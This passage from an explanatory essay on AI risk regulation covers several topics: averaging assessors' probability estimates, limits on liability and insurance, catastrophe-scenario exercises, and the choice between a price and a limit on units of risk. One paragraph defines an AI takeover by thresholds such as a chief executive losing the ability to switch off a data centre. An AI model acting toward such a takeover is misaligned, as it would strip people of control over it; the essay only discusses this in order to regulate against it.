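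The AI Futures Project does not address Shlegeris directly, but its plan to average several assessors with employee-level access partly addresses his doubt, because access reduces ignorance and averaging reduces individual mistakes. If five assessors make independent errors of equal size, the typical error of their average is 45% of one assessor's. If each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same companies are pressing all of them, the figure is 77%. With that correlation, even a hundred assessors would reduce it only to 71%.

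The method of averaging matters too. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their ordinary average is 3.7%, so the company fails a 1% limit. If it persuaded only the most worried assessor to say 1%, the average would drop to 0.7% and it would pass. A geometric mean, which multiplies the three estimates and takes the cube root, gives 1% for the original estimates. It is less sensitive to one very high estimate, which is a drawback if that estimate is right.

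Assessors would also have to agree on what they are estimating, because two assessors with identical views of the future could give very different probabilities if they defined a takeover differently. The project suggests that a takeover could count as soon as a company's chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or only after a billion people have died. It prefers early definitions like the first, since governments may no longer be able to intervene by the time a late one applies.

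### Estimates with money behind them

An assessor who loses money when an estimate is wrong has more reason to get it right. Liability is meant to put the developer in that position by making it pay for the harm it causes. But no court would remain to make it pay after human extinction, and even after a smaller catastrophe, a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, so it has a tenth of the incentive it should have to reduce the risk.

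Insurance gives another party a financial reason to estimate the risk. If $10 billion of cover costs $20 million a year, the insurer presumably puts the chance of a full payout in a given year below 0.2%. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers could make frontier AI safer by charging riskier companies more, monitoring their behaviour and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

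Insurance can also increase the risk, because a company with cover has less to lose from an accident. Trout notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers, and even encouraging policyholders to hide information. He proposes requiring cover for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and encouraging the creation of one specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through subsidiaries. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but its premiums would give the regulator only one estimate to work from. Premiums would also not reflect damage beyond the policy's limit.

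Insurers have some practice estimating losses from disasters that have never happened. In 2024, the US terrorism insurance programme asked them to do this for an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a similar exercise for AI. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, underwriters working independently would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would then repeat the process with new scenarios.

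Carpenter and colleagues worry most that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Repeating the exercise lengthens the list but never completes it, so a total that covers only imagined disasters will probably be too low. If the omissions lower every use's estimated risk by the same proportion, the regulator still divides R correctly in the three-use example, although the true total is higher than it intended. More likely, the newest models have the most unimagined dangers, so they would look safer than they are and receive too many units.

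### A price or a limit

A regulator that can't measure benefits could leave that judgment to developers by charging for each unit of risk, but it wouldn't know how many units they would take. A fixed limit would settle the number, though the regulator wouldn't know how much benefit it had given up. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the better choice between a price and a limit depends on how fast the benefit of each further unit falls and how fast its harm rises.

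Suppose the benefit of the next unit of risk is either 8 − 0.1r or 12 − 0.1r, where r is the number of units already taken. The two cases are equally likely, and the regulator has to act before it knows which is true. The fiftieth unit does 5 of harm. The regulator can either limit risk to 50 units or charge 5 per unit. Faced with the charge, developers take 30 units in the first case and 70 in the second:

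| Harm of each further unit | Best amount of risk in each case | Average loss with a limit of 50 | Average loss with a charge of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 | 30 or 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Rises as fast as the benefit falls | 40 or 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Rises four times as fast | 46 or 54 | 4 | 64 |

Catastrophic AI risk belongs in the first row, because a unit of risk is a probability and expected harm rises in proportion to probability. At the earlier figure of $3 billion per unit, the fiftieth unit adds as much expected harm as the first. A charge of $3 billion per unit would therefore lead developers to the right amount of risk, whatever their benefits turned out to be.

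This argument requires assessors to measure risk accurately and companies to be able to pay. If the regulator can reliably measure only computing power, a limit may be better than a charge. If most of the hazard comes late in development, as Gan assumes, the harm from further progress climbs steeply. A limit on computing power would then be safer, because a charge set slightly too low could let companies go much too far, and the regulator could not correct it after a catastrophe. A limit is also necessary if society has decided not to exceed R for any benefit.

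Tradable permits would keep that limit and still produce a price. The regulator could learn from the price what developers would pay for one more unit of risk, although racing would inflate their bids. The price would not reveal whether a unit certified by assessors was really a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.
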